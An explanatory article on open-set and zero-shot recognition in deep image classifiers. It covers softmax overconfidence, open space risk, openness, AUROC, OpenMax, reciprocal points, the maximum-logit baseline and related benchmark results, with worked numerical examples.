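# Open-set recognition and zero-shot generalisation in deep learning: definitions, benchmarks and evidence

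## What does a classifier do with a category it was never trained on?

An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one of the categories it was trained on, even if the object belongs to none of them. Open-set recognition and zero-shot recognition are two other ways for a machine-learning model to handle an input from a new category. In open-set recognition, the model rejects the input as unknown. In zero-shot recognition, it names the new category, usually with the help of a written description. Much of the research concerns image classification.

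Suppose a classifier trained on labelled photographs of horses, cows and dogs is shown a zebra. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) mention two less tidy cases of the same problem: a food classifier whose users upload selfies, and a self-driving car that meets an object absent from its training data and should hand control back to the driver.

### From picture to probabilities

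A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The first layer takes in the picture's pixels, and the later layers turn them into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, called the picture's embedding. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the final layer can separate the embeddings of pictures from different categories.

That final layer computes one score, called a logit, for each category. Each category has its own list of weights, one for each number in the embedding. To score the horse category, the network multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching horse weight, adds up the products (this sum is a dot product) and adds a constant. It does the same for cow and dog with their own weights. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

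A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The recipe, as the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* sets it out, is to raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the total. Suppose the zebra photograph scores 5 for horse, 2 for cow and 1 for dog:

| | Horse | Cow | Dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
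| Score | 5 | 2 | 1 | |
| e to the power of the score | 148.4 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 158.5 |
| Probability | 94% | 5% | 2% | 100% (before rounding) |

Given an input from a category it was never trained on, a classifier can still answer "horse" with a probability of 94%. The arithmetic is correct. Softmax divides 100% among the categories on the list, which doesn't include "none of these". An example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* shows that even three identical scores become probabilities of one third each.

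Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which might have shown that the zebra didn't belong to any of the categories. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If 10 is subtracted from every score in the table, the photograph scores −5, −8 and −9 and matches none of the three categories well, but the probabilities are still 94%, 5% and 2%. A picture that fits "horse" strongly can therefore get the same probability as one that fits every category badly, but "horse" least badly.

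Adding a fourth option, "none", with its score fixed at 0 would help only if the zebra's scores for the known animals were low. An exercise in the Dive into Deep Learning chapter uses such an option for a shopper who can choose apples, oranges or neither. With animal scores of 5, 2 and 1, "none" gets 0.6%, and with scores of −5, −8 and −9 it gets 99.3%. But the developer had no zebras to train on, so nothing in training pushed the zebra's scores down. The developer could collect an "other" category and train on that. Bendale and Boult (2015) acknowledge this in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, but they point out that nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object. An "other" category full of chairs and teapots may do very little to help the classifier reject zebras.

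Ordinary classifiers rely on the closed-set assumption that every test input belongs to one of the categories fixed in advance. Bendale and Boult give examples where this assumption fails. A network trained on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection whose standard version has 1,000 categories, classified a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, argue that the softmax layer's closed-set assumption makes deep networks more vulnerable to unknown categories than older methods. This seems to put slightly too much blame on softmax, since any rule that just picks the highest score also assigns every input to a known category.

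The probability is sometimes low when the answer is wrong, but a high probability is weak evidence that the answer is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. They attributed this to the exponential, which turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. In the table above, a lead of 3 points makes "horse" about 20 times as probable as "cow".

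### Rejecting the zebra or naming it

A classifier trained on horses, cows and dogs can reject a picture of a zebra without any information about zebras. It needs only a score that tends to be high for the three trained categories and low for everything else, and a threshold below which it answers "unknown". To name the zebra, a system also needs a source for the name. Someone might supply the word "zebra" with the description "like a horse, with black and white stripes", and the system would then check how well the picture fits the description.

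Open-set and zero-shot systems also make different mistakes. An open-set system may reject a horse as unknown because it is muddy and half hidden by a fence. A zero-shot system with "zebra" added to its list may apply that label to an okapi, a striped-legged relative of the giraffe, because the longer list still leaves out some animals.

Naming a category often means comparing two embeddings, one from the picture and one from the description, usually by cosine similarity. Each embedding is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling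 the first embedding to (6, 8) leaves the similarity unchanged, because only direction counts. A classifier's ordinary score is also a dot product, but with a constant added and no division by length.

### New categories and new conditions

In a semantic shift, the test images contain categories that were absent from the training images. In a covariate shift, the same categories look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates both with a vehicle whose vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. Encountering a bicycle, which the system was never trained on, is a semantic shift. Driving at night is a covariate shift, and the system will probably perform worse even though the categories may be familiar.

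*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes covariate shift in statistical terms, as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given an input the same. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training. Wang and colleagues offer a version that is easier to apply to a photograph, separating the properties that determine a picture's category from those that can vary without changing it. In a picture of a horse, the animal's body shape determines the category, while the weather can vary.

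Whether an input belongs to a new category or is an unusual example of a known one depends on the labels, though. Stripes help to distinguish a zebra from a horse, but a shirt with stripes still belongs in the category "shirt". If the developer had sorted the same photographs into "hoofed animal" and "dog", the zebra would be an unusual-looking hoofed animal, and a system that rejected it as unknown would be wrong.

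Training teaches a classifier to ignore lighting and background, so developers generally want it to keep classifying under a covariate shift and to refuse only under a semantic one. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might refuse any scan that looks unlike its training data, even if the scan belongs to a known category.

In practice, a change in category tends to come with a change in the general look of the pictures, so a good test result doesn't show which of the two a detector picked up. If the horse pictures come from farms and the zebra pictures from safaris, a detector can score well by reacting to dry grass. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of a common test in which a network trained on ImageNet must flag photographs from Places, a collection of scenes.

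### Measuring success

The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the fraction of examples on which its top-scoring category matches the true label. Accuracy on the training pictures doesn't show how well a classifier handles new ones, because it could have memorised the answers. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out test data, which are examples not used in training. About 10,000 test examples are needed to be 95% confident that the measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true figure, according to a calculation in Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*.

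An ordinary test set contains new photographs of the categories a classifier was trained on. A score of 99% on horses, cows and dogs in such a test is evidence of generalisation, but it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a zebra.

Accuracy at telling known inputs from unknown ones is misleading when most inputs are known. If 95 of 100 pictures belong to known classes and the other five show zebras, which the classifier was never trained on, a detector that accepts every picture is 95% accurate but detects none of the zebras. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used a measure from signal detection, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of known inputs that a detector accepts against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen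 known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half.

It is easy to compute by hand. Suppose three known pictures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown pictures score 0.8 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one known and one unknown:

| Known score | Against unknown 0.8 | Against unknown 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right order | right order |
| 0.7 | wrong order | right order |
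| 0.4 | wrong order | right order |

Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

The digit classifier was 91% confident in noise on average, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for telling real digits from that noise by confidence alone. Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the real digits mostly scored even higher, so 91% was a low confidence for that network.

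A working system can use only one threshold at a time, so researchers often add a second measure, the false-positive rate at 95% recall. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known inputs, then measure the fraction of unknown inputs it also accepts. A lower rate is better. *In or Out?* (2023) defines the measure this way. The name can mislead because a "positive" here is a known input, so a false positive is an unknown input that the detector accepts, such as a zebra classified as a horse, not a false alarm. This usage is still current, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

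In the small example, accepting at least 95% of three known pictures means accepting all three, which puts the threshold at 0.4. The unknown picture at 0.8 is accepted and the one at 0.3 is rejected, so the rate is 50%. The lowest-scoring known picture alone sets the threshold, so a detector that gives untypical horses low scores does worse on this measure. AUROC partly averages out that effect.

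Neither number reflects how rare unknown inputs are. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows an unknown animal. A detector that accepts 95% of the known animals would still wrongly reject about 50 horses, cows and dogs, and correctly reject at most one zebra, so nearly every rejection would be an error, however high the AUROC.

### Two rounds of training

Most developers now start from a network that somebody has already trained on a large general collection (pretraining) and continue training it on a smaller collection of their own (fine-tuning), instead of training a network once on one set of photographs, as in the example so far. Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning* uses the example of a shop that wants to recognise types of chair. The developer copies every layer except the last from a network pretrained on ImageNet, adds a new last layer with one output per type of chair, and trains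 the result on chair photographs. The new layer starts from random numbers, while the copied layers need only small adjustments because what they compute about edges, textures and shapes is also useful for chairs.

The same chapter then builds a hot dog detector from a pretrained network whose final layer turns 512 features into scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories. The developer replaces that layer with one that has two outputs, hot dog and not hot dog, and fine-tunes the network on 2,000 photographs. The category is new only to the replacement layer. The copied layers had already been trained on labelled hot dogs, because hot dog is number 934 on ImageNet's list, as a reader noted in the discussion forum for Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning*.

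This does no harm in a lesson on fine-tuning, but it would invalidate a claim about new categories, and the zebra example is open to the same doubt. The developer's own photographs showed only horses, cows and dogs, but if the pretraining collection included zebras, the embedding may already separate them from horses, and success at rejecting or naming them would be much less surprising. Papers use the word "unseen" for a category missing from the pretraining data, the labelled training set, the fine-tuning data, the list of labels available at test time, or the examples in a prompt. Interpreting a result about an unseen category therefore requires knowing which of these it was missing from.

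## What does "open-set recognition" mean?

In open-set recognition, a known class is one that the classifier learned to output, and an unknown class is one that it didn't. A classifier that can reject inputs as well as label them can make three kinds of error. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, call these false acceptance, false rejection and misidentification. If the known classes are horses, cows and dogs, labelling a zebra "horse" is a false acceptance, rejecting a horse is a false rejection, and labelling a horse "cow" is a misidentification.

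Some classifiers decline to answer when a picture could equally well show a horse or a cow, but still assume that it shows one of the known animals. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, distinguish this task from open-set recognition. Such a classifier might label a zebra as a horse instead of declining to answer, because a zebra looks much more like a horse than a cow.

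### Open space

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the task its first formal definition. They treat a picture's list of numbers as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Pictures of horses form a cluster there. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space among its classes, so the region it labels "horse" contains both the cluster and a vast area with no training pictures. Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from all known training data "open space". In their illustration, a raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the boundary that separates dogs from frogs and birds, because nothing limits how far the dog region extends.

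They argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning any label in open space. Their measure of how often it does so anyway is the open space risk:

open space risk = volume of open space labelled "horse" ÷ total volume labelled "horse"

Suppose a classifier labels an area of 50 as "horse" and 40 of that is open space. Its open space risk is 40/50, or 0.8. Shrinking the area to 12, with 2 in open space, lowers the risk to 2/12, or about 0.17. The formula covers one class at a time. For several known classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) pools the open space that the classifier assigns to any of them.

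Reducing this risk is easy if nothing else matters. A classifier that accepts only near-copies of its training pictures labels almost no open space, but it also rejects most new horses. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the classifier that minimises a sum:

open space risk + λ × training error

The constant λ sets how heavily mistakes on the training data count against the risk of labelling open space.

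### Why the risk is hard to compute

Scheirer and colleagues offered the ratio as only one possible way to express the idea, and warned that computing it might be intractable. One difficulty is deciding where open space begins. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, draw a ball of fixed radius around every training point and count everything outside the balls as open space. A small radius leaves many new pictures of horses in open space, while a large one may put the zebra inside a ball.

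High dimensions cause another problem, as a calculation by Scheirer and colleagues shows. If a classifier has one flat boundary and its training data fill a ball of radius 1 centred on that boundary, it labels half of a ball of radius 2 with the same centre "horse". In two dimensions, a quarter of that half lies within the smaller ball, so the open space risk is 75%. In ten dimensions, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the risk is 99.9%. A typical embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the risk is practically 100% for every classifier of this type, good or bad. Scheirer and colleagues' own method confines the class to a slab between two parallel boundaries. A slab's share of the ball shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so this measure couldn't rank slabs either. They replaced it with a formula based on the slab's width.

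Deep networks add a difficulty because training shapes the space in which distances are measured. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) rejects the assumption that class membership becomes steadily less probable with distance from known data, arguing that it holds for only a few shallow models. It instead defines open space by the strength of the network's internal outputs, called activations. A point that the network accepts lies in open space if its activations are weaker than those of the known training examples by some margin. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) calls restricting open space directly almost impossible and limits the risk indirectly, using distances to learned reference points.

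Even an exact value of open space risk would miss some errors. If the network's embedding places zebras among the horses, the zebras aren't in open space, and a classifier with zero open space risk will still call them horses. The ratio also measures volume, not probability, so a region where no photograph ever lands counts as much as a region of the same size full of zebras. Geng and colleagues describe the definition as mainly theoretical but a useful guide for designing methods, which seems about right. In experiments, the "unknown" classes are unknown only to the classifier. Researchers set them aside during training and measure how well the classifier rejects them.

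### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Geng and colleagues sort classes by what the developer has at training time, using terms adapted from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary:

| Type of class | Available in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples of the class | Horses, cows and dogs |
| Known unknown | Examples labelled only as "not one of these" | A folder of assorted backgrounds |
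| Unknown known | No examples, but a description or similar information | Zebras, if someone supplies "like a horse, with stripes" |
| Unknown unknown | Neither examples nor a description | Zebras, if nobody thought of them |

Open-set recognition involves rejecting inputs from "unknown unknowns", which are classes the model has no training examples or descriptions of. If the model has a description of a class but no training examples, the class is an "unknown known", and zero-shot learning involves naming it. An animal the model was never trained on can therefore move from the first category to the second when a description of it is added, even though its appearance hasn't changed.

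These names are not standard. Geng and colleagues added the "unknown known" row to an earlier scheme. Yang and colleagues use "unknown unknown" for any test category that matches no training category, which would include a zebra with a description. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) divides classes only into known and unknown. A claim to handle "unknown unknowns" is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition of the term, especially if the developer trained the system on a large set of miscellaneous negative examples.

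### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a test is. It uses the number of classes in training, the number in testing and the number of target classes that the system has to identify:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

A value of 0% means the test is completely closed, and values closer to 100% mean it is more open. The square root makes the value rise more slowly, so adding a moderate number of classes doesn't bring it close to 100%.

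Geng and colleagues found a case in which the formula breaks down. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, the fraction is 20/18 and the openness is about −5%. They argued that the number of targets shouldn't matter and replaced it with the number of training classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (training classes + testing classes))

The two versions agree whenever the system has to identify exactly the classes it trained on, which is the usual arrangement.

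In a common small test, a classifier trains on six of the ten handwritten digits and has to reject the other four. The test classes are all ten digits, including the six known ones, so the revised formula gives an openness of 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists a much more open test on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Its openness is 1 − √(40/220), or about 57%.

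The revised measure depends only on the ratio of unknown to known classes. A test with 60 known and 40 unknown classes also has an openness of 13%, although telling 60 classes apart may be much harder than telling six apart. The measure doesn't depend on how many test pictures come from unknown classes, either.

More seriously, openness ignores how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, so although it describes how a test was put together, it is a poor guide to difficulty. If the known classes are six breeds of horse, the openness is 13% whether the four unknown classes are other breeds or types of lorry, yet lorries should be far easier to reject. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) offers evidence that similarity matters a great deal. In its tests on groups of ImageNet categories, most detectors' AUROC was nearly 40% higher for the largest change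 in category than for the smallest.

### Neighbouring tasks

Several other tasks involve unfamiliar inputs. The table shows how each kind of system would ideally respond after training on ordinary photographs of horses, cows and dogs.

| Task | Ordinary horse | Horse in infrared | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | "Horse" | "Horse" | "Unknown" |
| Out-of-distribution detection, broad sense | "Horse" | Flagged | Flagged |
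| Novelty detection | "Familiar" | "Familiar" | "New" |
| Anomaly detection | "Normal" | "Anomaly", if appearance matters | "Anomaly" |
| Open-world recognition | "Horse" | "Horse" | "Unknown", and later "zebra" |

Out-of-distribution detection is the task most similar to open-set recognition. Broadly defined, it covers any departure from the training data, but Yang and colleagues report that most research on it concerns new categories. They regard the two tasks as the same problem in image classification, studied under different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas out-of-distribution researchers take the unknown inputs from other datasets. Out-of-distribution researchers are also more willing to train on collections of outliers. Open-set researchers tend to avoid this because it gives the system a hint about what "unknown" inputs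 look like.

Miyai and colleagues go further and argue that open-set recognition has merged into out-of-distribution detection for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. In leading venues up to June 2024, they counted 13 papers that applied these models to out-of-distribution detection and none that applied them to open-set recognition. But researchers had kept the practice of splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes, so open-set recognition partly survives under the name of out-of-distribution detection. The meaning of "unknown" has also shifted, from a class missing from the training data to one missing from the list of names that the user supplies.

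Novelty detection separates new inputs from familiar ones without sorting the familiar ones into classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat it as the extreme case of open-set recognition with a single known class, while Yang and colleagues allow several known classes. Anomaly detection likewise treats everything normal as one group. It is typically used in factory inspection, where the system should flag a scratched component even though it belongs to the same category as an intact one. According to Salehi and colleagues, the training data for anomaly detection may contain a few undetected anomalies, whereas the other tasks assume clean data. They add that researchers often use all these names interchangeably.

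An open-set classifier can keep rejecting pictures of zebras as unknown, but an open-world recognition system must also learn zebras as a new class. Bendale and Boult define open-world recognition as a cycle. The system rejects the zebra pictures, people label them, and once there are enough, the classifier learns "zebra" as a fourth class without retraining from scratch. It must then reject whatever falls outside all four classes. Bendale and Boult would ideally automate every step, but their version relies on human labels. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes a similar cycle in which the model has to discover the new concepts itself.

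### Other things called "open-set"

Face recognition researchers used the term before Scheirer and colleagues formalised it. A face identification system compares a new picture, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled people. In the closed-set version, every probe shows somebody in the gallery. In the open-set version, many probes show people who aren't in the gallery. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) point out in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that this is normal for real systems. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) gives the example of a system that checks faces against a watch list and should reject people who aren't on it.

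This task also involves rejection, but "known" now means enrolled. In the standard system Erlygin and colleagues describe, the software finds the gallery embedding with the highest cosine similarity to the probe and accepts the match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The same procedure works for speakers' voices and individual whales. The network needn't have trained on anyone in the gallery, since enrolling a new person only requires storing an embedding. Someone whose photographs were in the training data still counts as unknown if they aren't enrolled. Some researchers rule out that overlap. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), for example, keeps the unknown people out of both training and enrolment.

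Such systems usually rely on metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. *ScaleFace* (2022) calls metric learning the leading approach to "open-set classification". In this field, the term often means only that the people or classes in the test differ from those in training. A system might have to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger, or find the pictures most similar to a given one. These tasks test whether the embedding works for new classes, and a system can do well on them without labelling anything "unknown".

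For some object detectors and image taggers, "open-set" means being able to label new categories, which is nearly the opposite of rejecting them. The developers of Grounding DINO, a 2023 detector that finds objects from a written prompt, called its task open-set object detection because users can type in categories beyond a fixed list. Given the word "zebra", such a detector should draw a box around the animal and label it. "Open-vocabulary" is a clearer name for this ability. *MVT* (2025), a paper on labelling land cover in aerial and satellite images, uses "open-set" for systems that reject new categories and may learn them later, and "open-vocabulary" for systems that widen the range of labels.

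New uses of "open-set" continue to appear. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) introduces "open-set personalization" for assistants that process both images and text. The assistant has to notice something new that matters to its user, such as a new pet, and give it its own identity for later conversations. The paper contrasts this with open-set recognition, which typically just labels such an input "unknown".

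## How do classifiers reject unknown categories, and how well?

The simplest score for rejecting unknown categories is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on noise. The system rejects any input whose top probability falls below a threshold. The zebra from the first example, with scores of 5 for horse, 2 for cow and 1 for dog, has a top probability of 94% and would pass most thresholds.

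### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to replace the softmax step in a network that has already finished training. It checks whether an input's whole list of scores looks typical of the winning class. Pictures of hammerhead sharks, for example, also tend to score highly for other sharks and for whales, so a picture that scores highly for hammerhead alone is suspicious. The preparation has three steps:

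1. For each class, average the score lists of the training pictures that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from the class average, and keep the largest distances (the 20 largest in the ImageNet experiment).
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to those distances. It converts the distance of a new picture into a probability that the picture is an outlier for that class.

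At test time, OpenMax lowers the scores of the top few classes according to these probabilities and adds the removed points to an extra class called "unknown". Suppose the zebra has a 90% probability of being an outlier for "horse". If OpenMax cuts the horse score by 90% and leaves the other scores unchanged, "horse" drops from 5 to 0.5 and "unknown" gets 4.5. Softmax then gives "unknown" 88%, cow 7%, dog 3% and horse 2%. The full procedure also adjusts lower-ranked classes, but less strongly. The system rejects the picture if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

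Bendale and Boult tested this on 50,000 images from the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories, 15,000 from other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns built to get a high score for some class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points, and did especially well on the fooling images. Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but found that it usually fails to reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. Sun and Dong report that later researchers gradually abandoned extreme-value scores because they are complicated to compute.

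### Reciprocal points

Adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL), from 2021, changes the training instead. For each class, the network learns a reciprocal point, a location in the embedding space representing everything the class is not. The further a picture lies from the reciprocal point for "horse", the higher the predicted probability of "horse". At test time, the system scores each picture by its largest distance from any reciprocal point and rejects those with low scores. A stronger version, ARPL+CS, also trains a generator to produce substitutes for unknown classes, called "confusing samples", that lie equally far from all the reciprocal points.

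### The maximum logit

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) recommended the much simpler change of skipping softmax and using the highest logit as the score. Suppose a photograph of a known animal scores 10 for horse, 9.5 for cow and 2 for dog, because it could be either of the first two. Its top softmax probability is 62%, lower than the zebra's 94%, so a softmax threshold would reject it before the zebra. Its highest logit is 10 and the zebra's is 5, so a logit threshold would correctly reject the zebra first.

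Known classes tend to get higher logits because of the way training affects the length of embeddings. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the last layer adds no constants, doubling the length of an embedding doubles every logit. Take a picture that scores 2 for horse, 1 for cow and 0 for dog:

| | Probability of the correct class | After doubling the length | Loss |
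|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a horse | 67% | 87% | Falls from 0.41 to 0.14 |
| The picture shows a cow | 24% | 12% | Rises from 1.41 to 2.14 |

Training therefore lengthens the embeddings of pictures that the network classifies easily and keeps those of doubtful pictures short. Vaze and colleagues observed this in a network trained on six classes of small photographs. Embeddings of known and unknown pictures started at similar lengths, but those of known pictures grew much more during training. Length alone distinguished known from unknown pictures remarkably well. Softmax keeps part of this information, since a longer embedding widens the gaps between class scores, but it discards the overall level of those scores.

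### Small benchmarks and a weak baseline

Most research up to 2021 used six small tests. Three split a ten-class dataset into six known and four unknown classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier trains on four CIFAR-10 classes and must reject 10 or 50 classes from a related dataset. The hardest test is TinyImageNet, which has 180 unknown classes. Researchers usually average the results over five splits.

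The table gives AUROC, in percent, from the comparison by Vaze and colleagues. "Retrained" means that they applied their own improved training.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, as earlier papers reported it | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 57.6 |
| ARPL+CS | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
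| ARPL+CS, retrained | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 |
| Maximum softmax, retrained | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, retrained | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

OpenMax barely improves on the old softmax baseline here, which seems at least as good a reason to abandon it as its complexity. ARPL+CS appears far better than both, but the old baseline figures came from networks trained for only 30 passes over the data. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600 passes, with more varied image distortions and a better schedule for the size of each weight update. On TinyImageNet they also used label smoothing, which trains towards targets slightly below 100%. With these changes, the softmax baseline rose by 25 points on TinyImageNet. Switching from softmax to the logit added 0.3 to 3.5 points across the six tests.

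With the same improvements, ARPL+CS and the maximum logit differed by 0.03 points on average, though ARPL+CS took about three times as long to train on TinyImageNet. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from comparing well-trained new methods with a poorly trained baseline.

### Does accuracy on known classes predict rejection?

Vaze and colleagues argued that the better a classifier is at telling known classes apart, the better it is at rejecting unknown ones. Across the small benchmarks, the linear correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95. Differences between datasets probably account for part of this correlation, because digits are easy both to classify and to reject, while TinyImageNet is hard on both counts. But across training recipes on TinyImageNet alone, the correlation was still 0.93, and AUROC rose from about 69% to 84% as accuracy rose from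 64.3% to 85.3%.

They then tested networks of many designs trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. The unknown classes came from a larger version of ImageNet, whose categories form a tree, with "elephant" under "mammal", for example. They added up the steps along the tree from each candidate class to all the known ones, and used the totals to choose 1,000 distant classes as an "easy" set and 1,000 nearby ones as a "hard" set. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Squaring these figures shows that about 77% of the variation in AUROC goes with accuracy on the hard set, and about 40% on the easy set. Within a single family of networks, the ResNets, the correlation was almost perfect on both sets.

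The ImageNet test is one part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. The other three each cover a single kind of object: birds, cars or aircraft. They chose these because what counts as a new class depends on the labels, and training on 100 bird species leaves little doubt that a new class means a new species. An unknown bird is rated harder if it shares more of 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, with its most similar known species. The hardest unknown aircraft are variants from the same family as a known variant.

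With the maximum logit, AUROC fell from 88.3% for easy unknowns to 79.3% for hard ones on birds, from 90.7% to 82.3% on aircraft, and from 78.7% to 72.8% on ImageNet. ARPL was slightly better on ImageNet and worse on birds and aircraft. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the effect of making the unknowns more similar to the known classes.

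Vaze and colleagues use calibration to justify the link with accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Training with cross-entropy on unlimited data would produce a calibrated classifier. A more accurate network should therefore be closer to calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong.

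Calibration concerns errors on known classes, so good calibration doesn't imply that a classifier will reject unknown ones. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures of horses, cows and dogs with 94% confidence and gets 940 right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. If it also labels 1,000 zebras "horse" with 94% confidence, its calibration on known classes is unchanged, although only 47% of its 2,000 answers are right. Calibration can't explain the advantage of the maximum logit either. Subtracting a different constant from each picture's logits would leave calibration unchanged but could completely reorder the pictures by highest logit.

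Their other explanation, based on the length of embeddings, looks stronger. It implies that a training technique could raise accuracy and still harm rejection if it shortened the embeddings of known classes. Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, found two such techniques: CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, and MixUp, which blends two pictures. Both mix the labels to match. On TinyImageNet, both techniques raised accuracy and lowered AUROC in all seven networks tested. One network's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.3% with CutMix, while its AUROC fell from 80.8% to 75.0%. The embeddings did become shorter. Distorting individual pictures without mixing them improved both accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide to rejection among classifiers trained in similar ways, but improving it doesn't guarantee better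 rejection.

### Absent features and new ones

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that these scores mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on horses, cows and dogs has features that respond to parts such as manes and hooves. A teapot activates few of these features, so all its logits are low. But a zebra activates many of them, and its stripes may not lower the "horse" logit because training never required the network to learn a feature for stripes.

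In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and pictures of unknown classes about six. Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in photographs and recorded which activations changed, to find out which features respond to the object itself. They then divided the drop in the top logit for 857 pictures of unknown classes among four types of feature. Missing object features accounted for nearly all the variation in this drop between pictures. In the picture with the lowest top logit, missing object features lowered the logit by 6.2 points, while the other three types together lowered it by about 1.3.

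They also tested three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the data. It did, with an AUROC of 88% against 60% on CIFAR-10. The second was that hiding a known object would make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects cut AUROC from 67% to 54%, close to chance. The third was that training on additional classes would help by giving the network more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class problem raised AUROC from 76% to 89%, although none of them were among the known classes or the classes the network had to reject.

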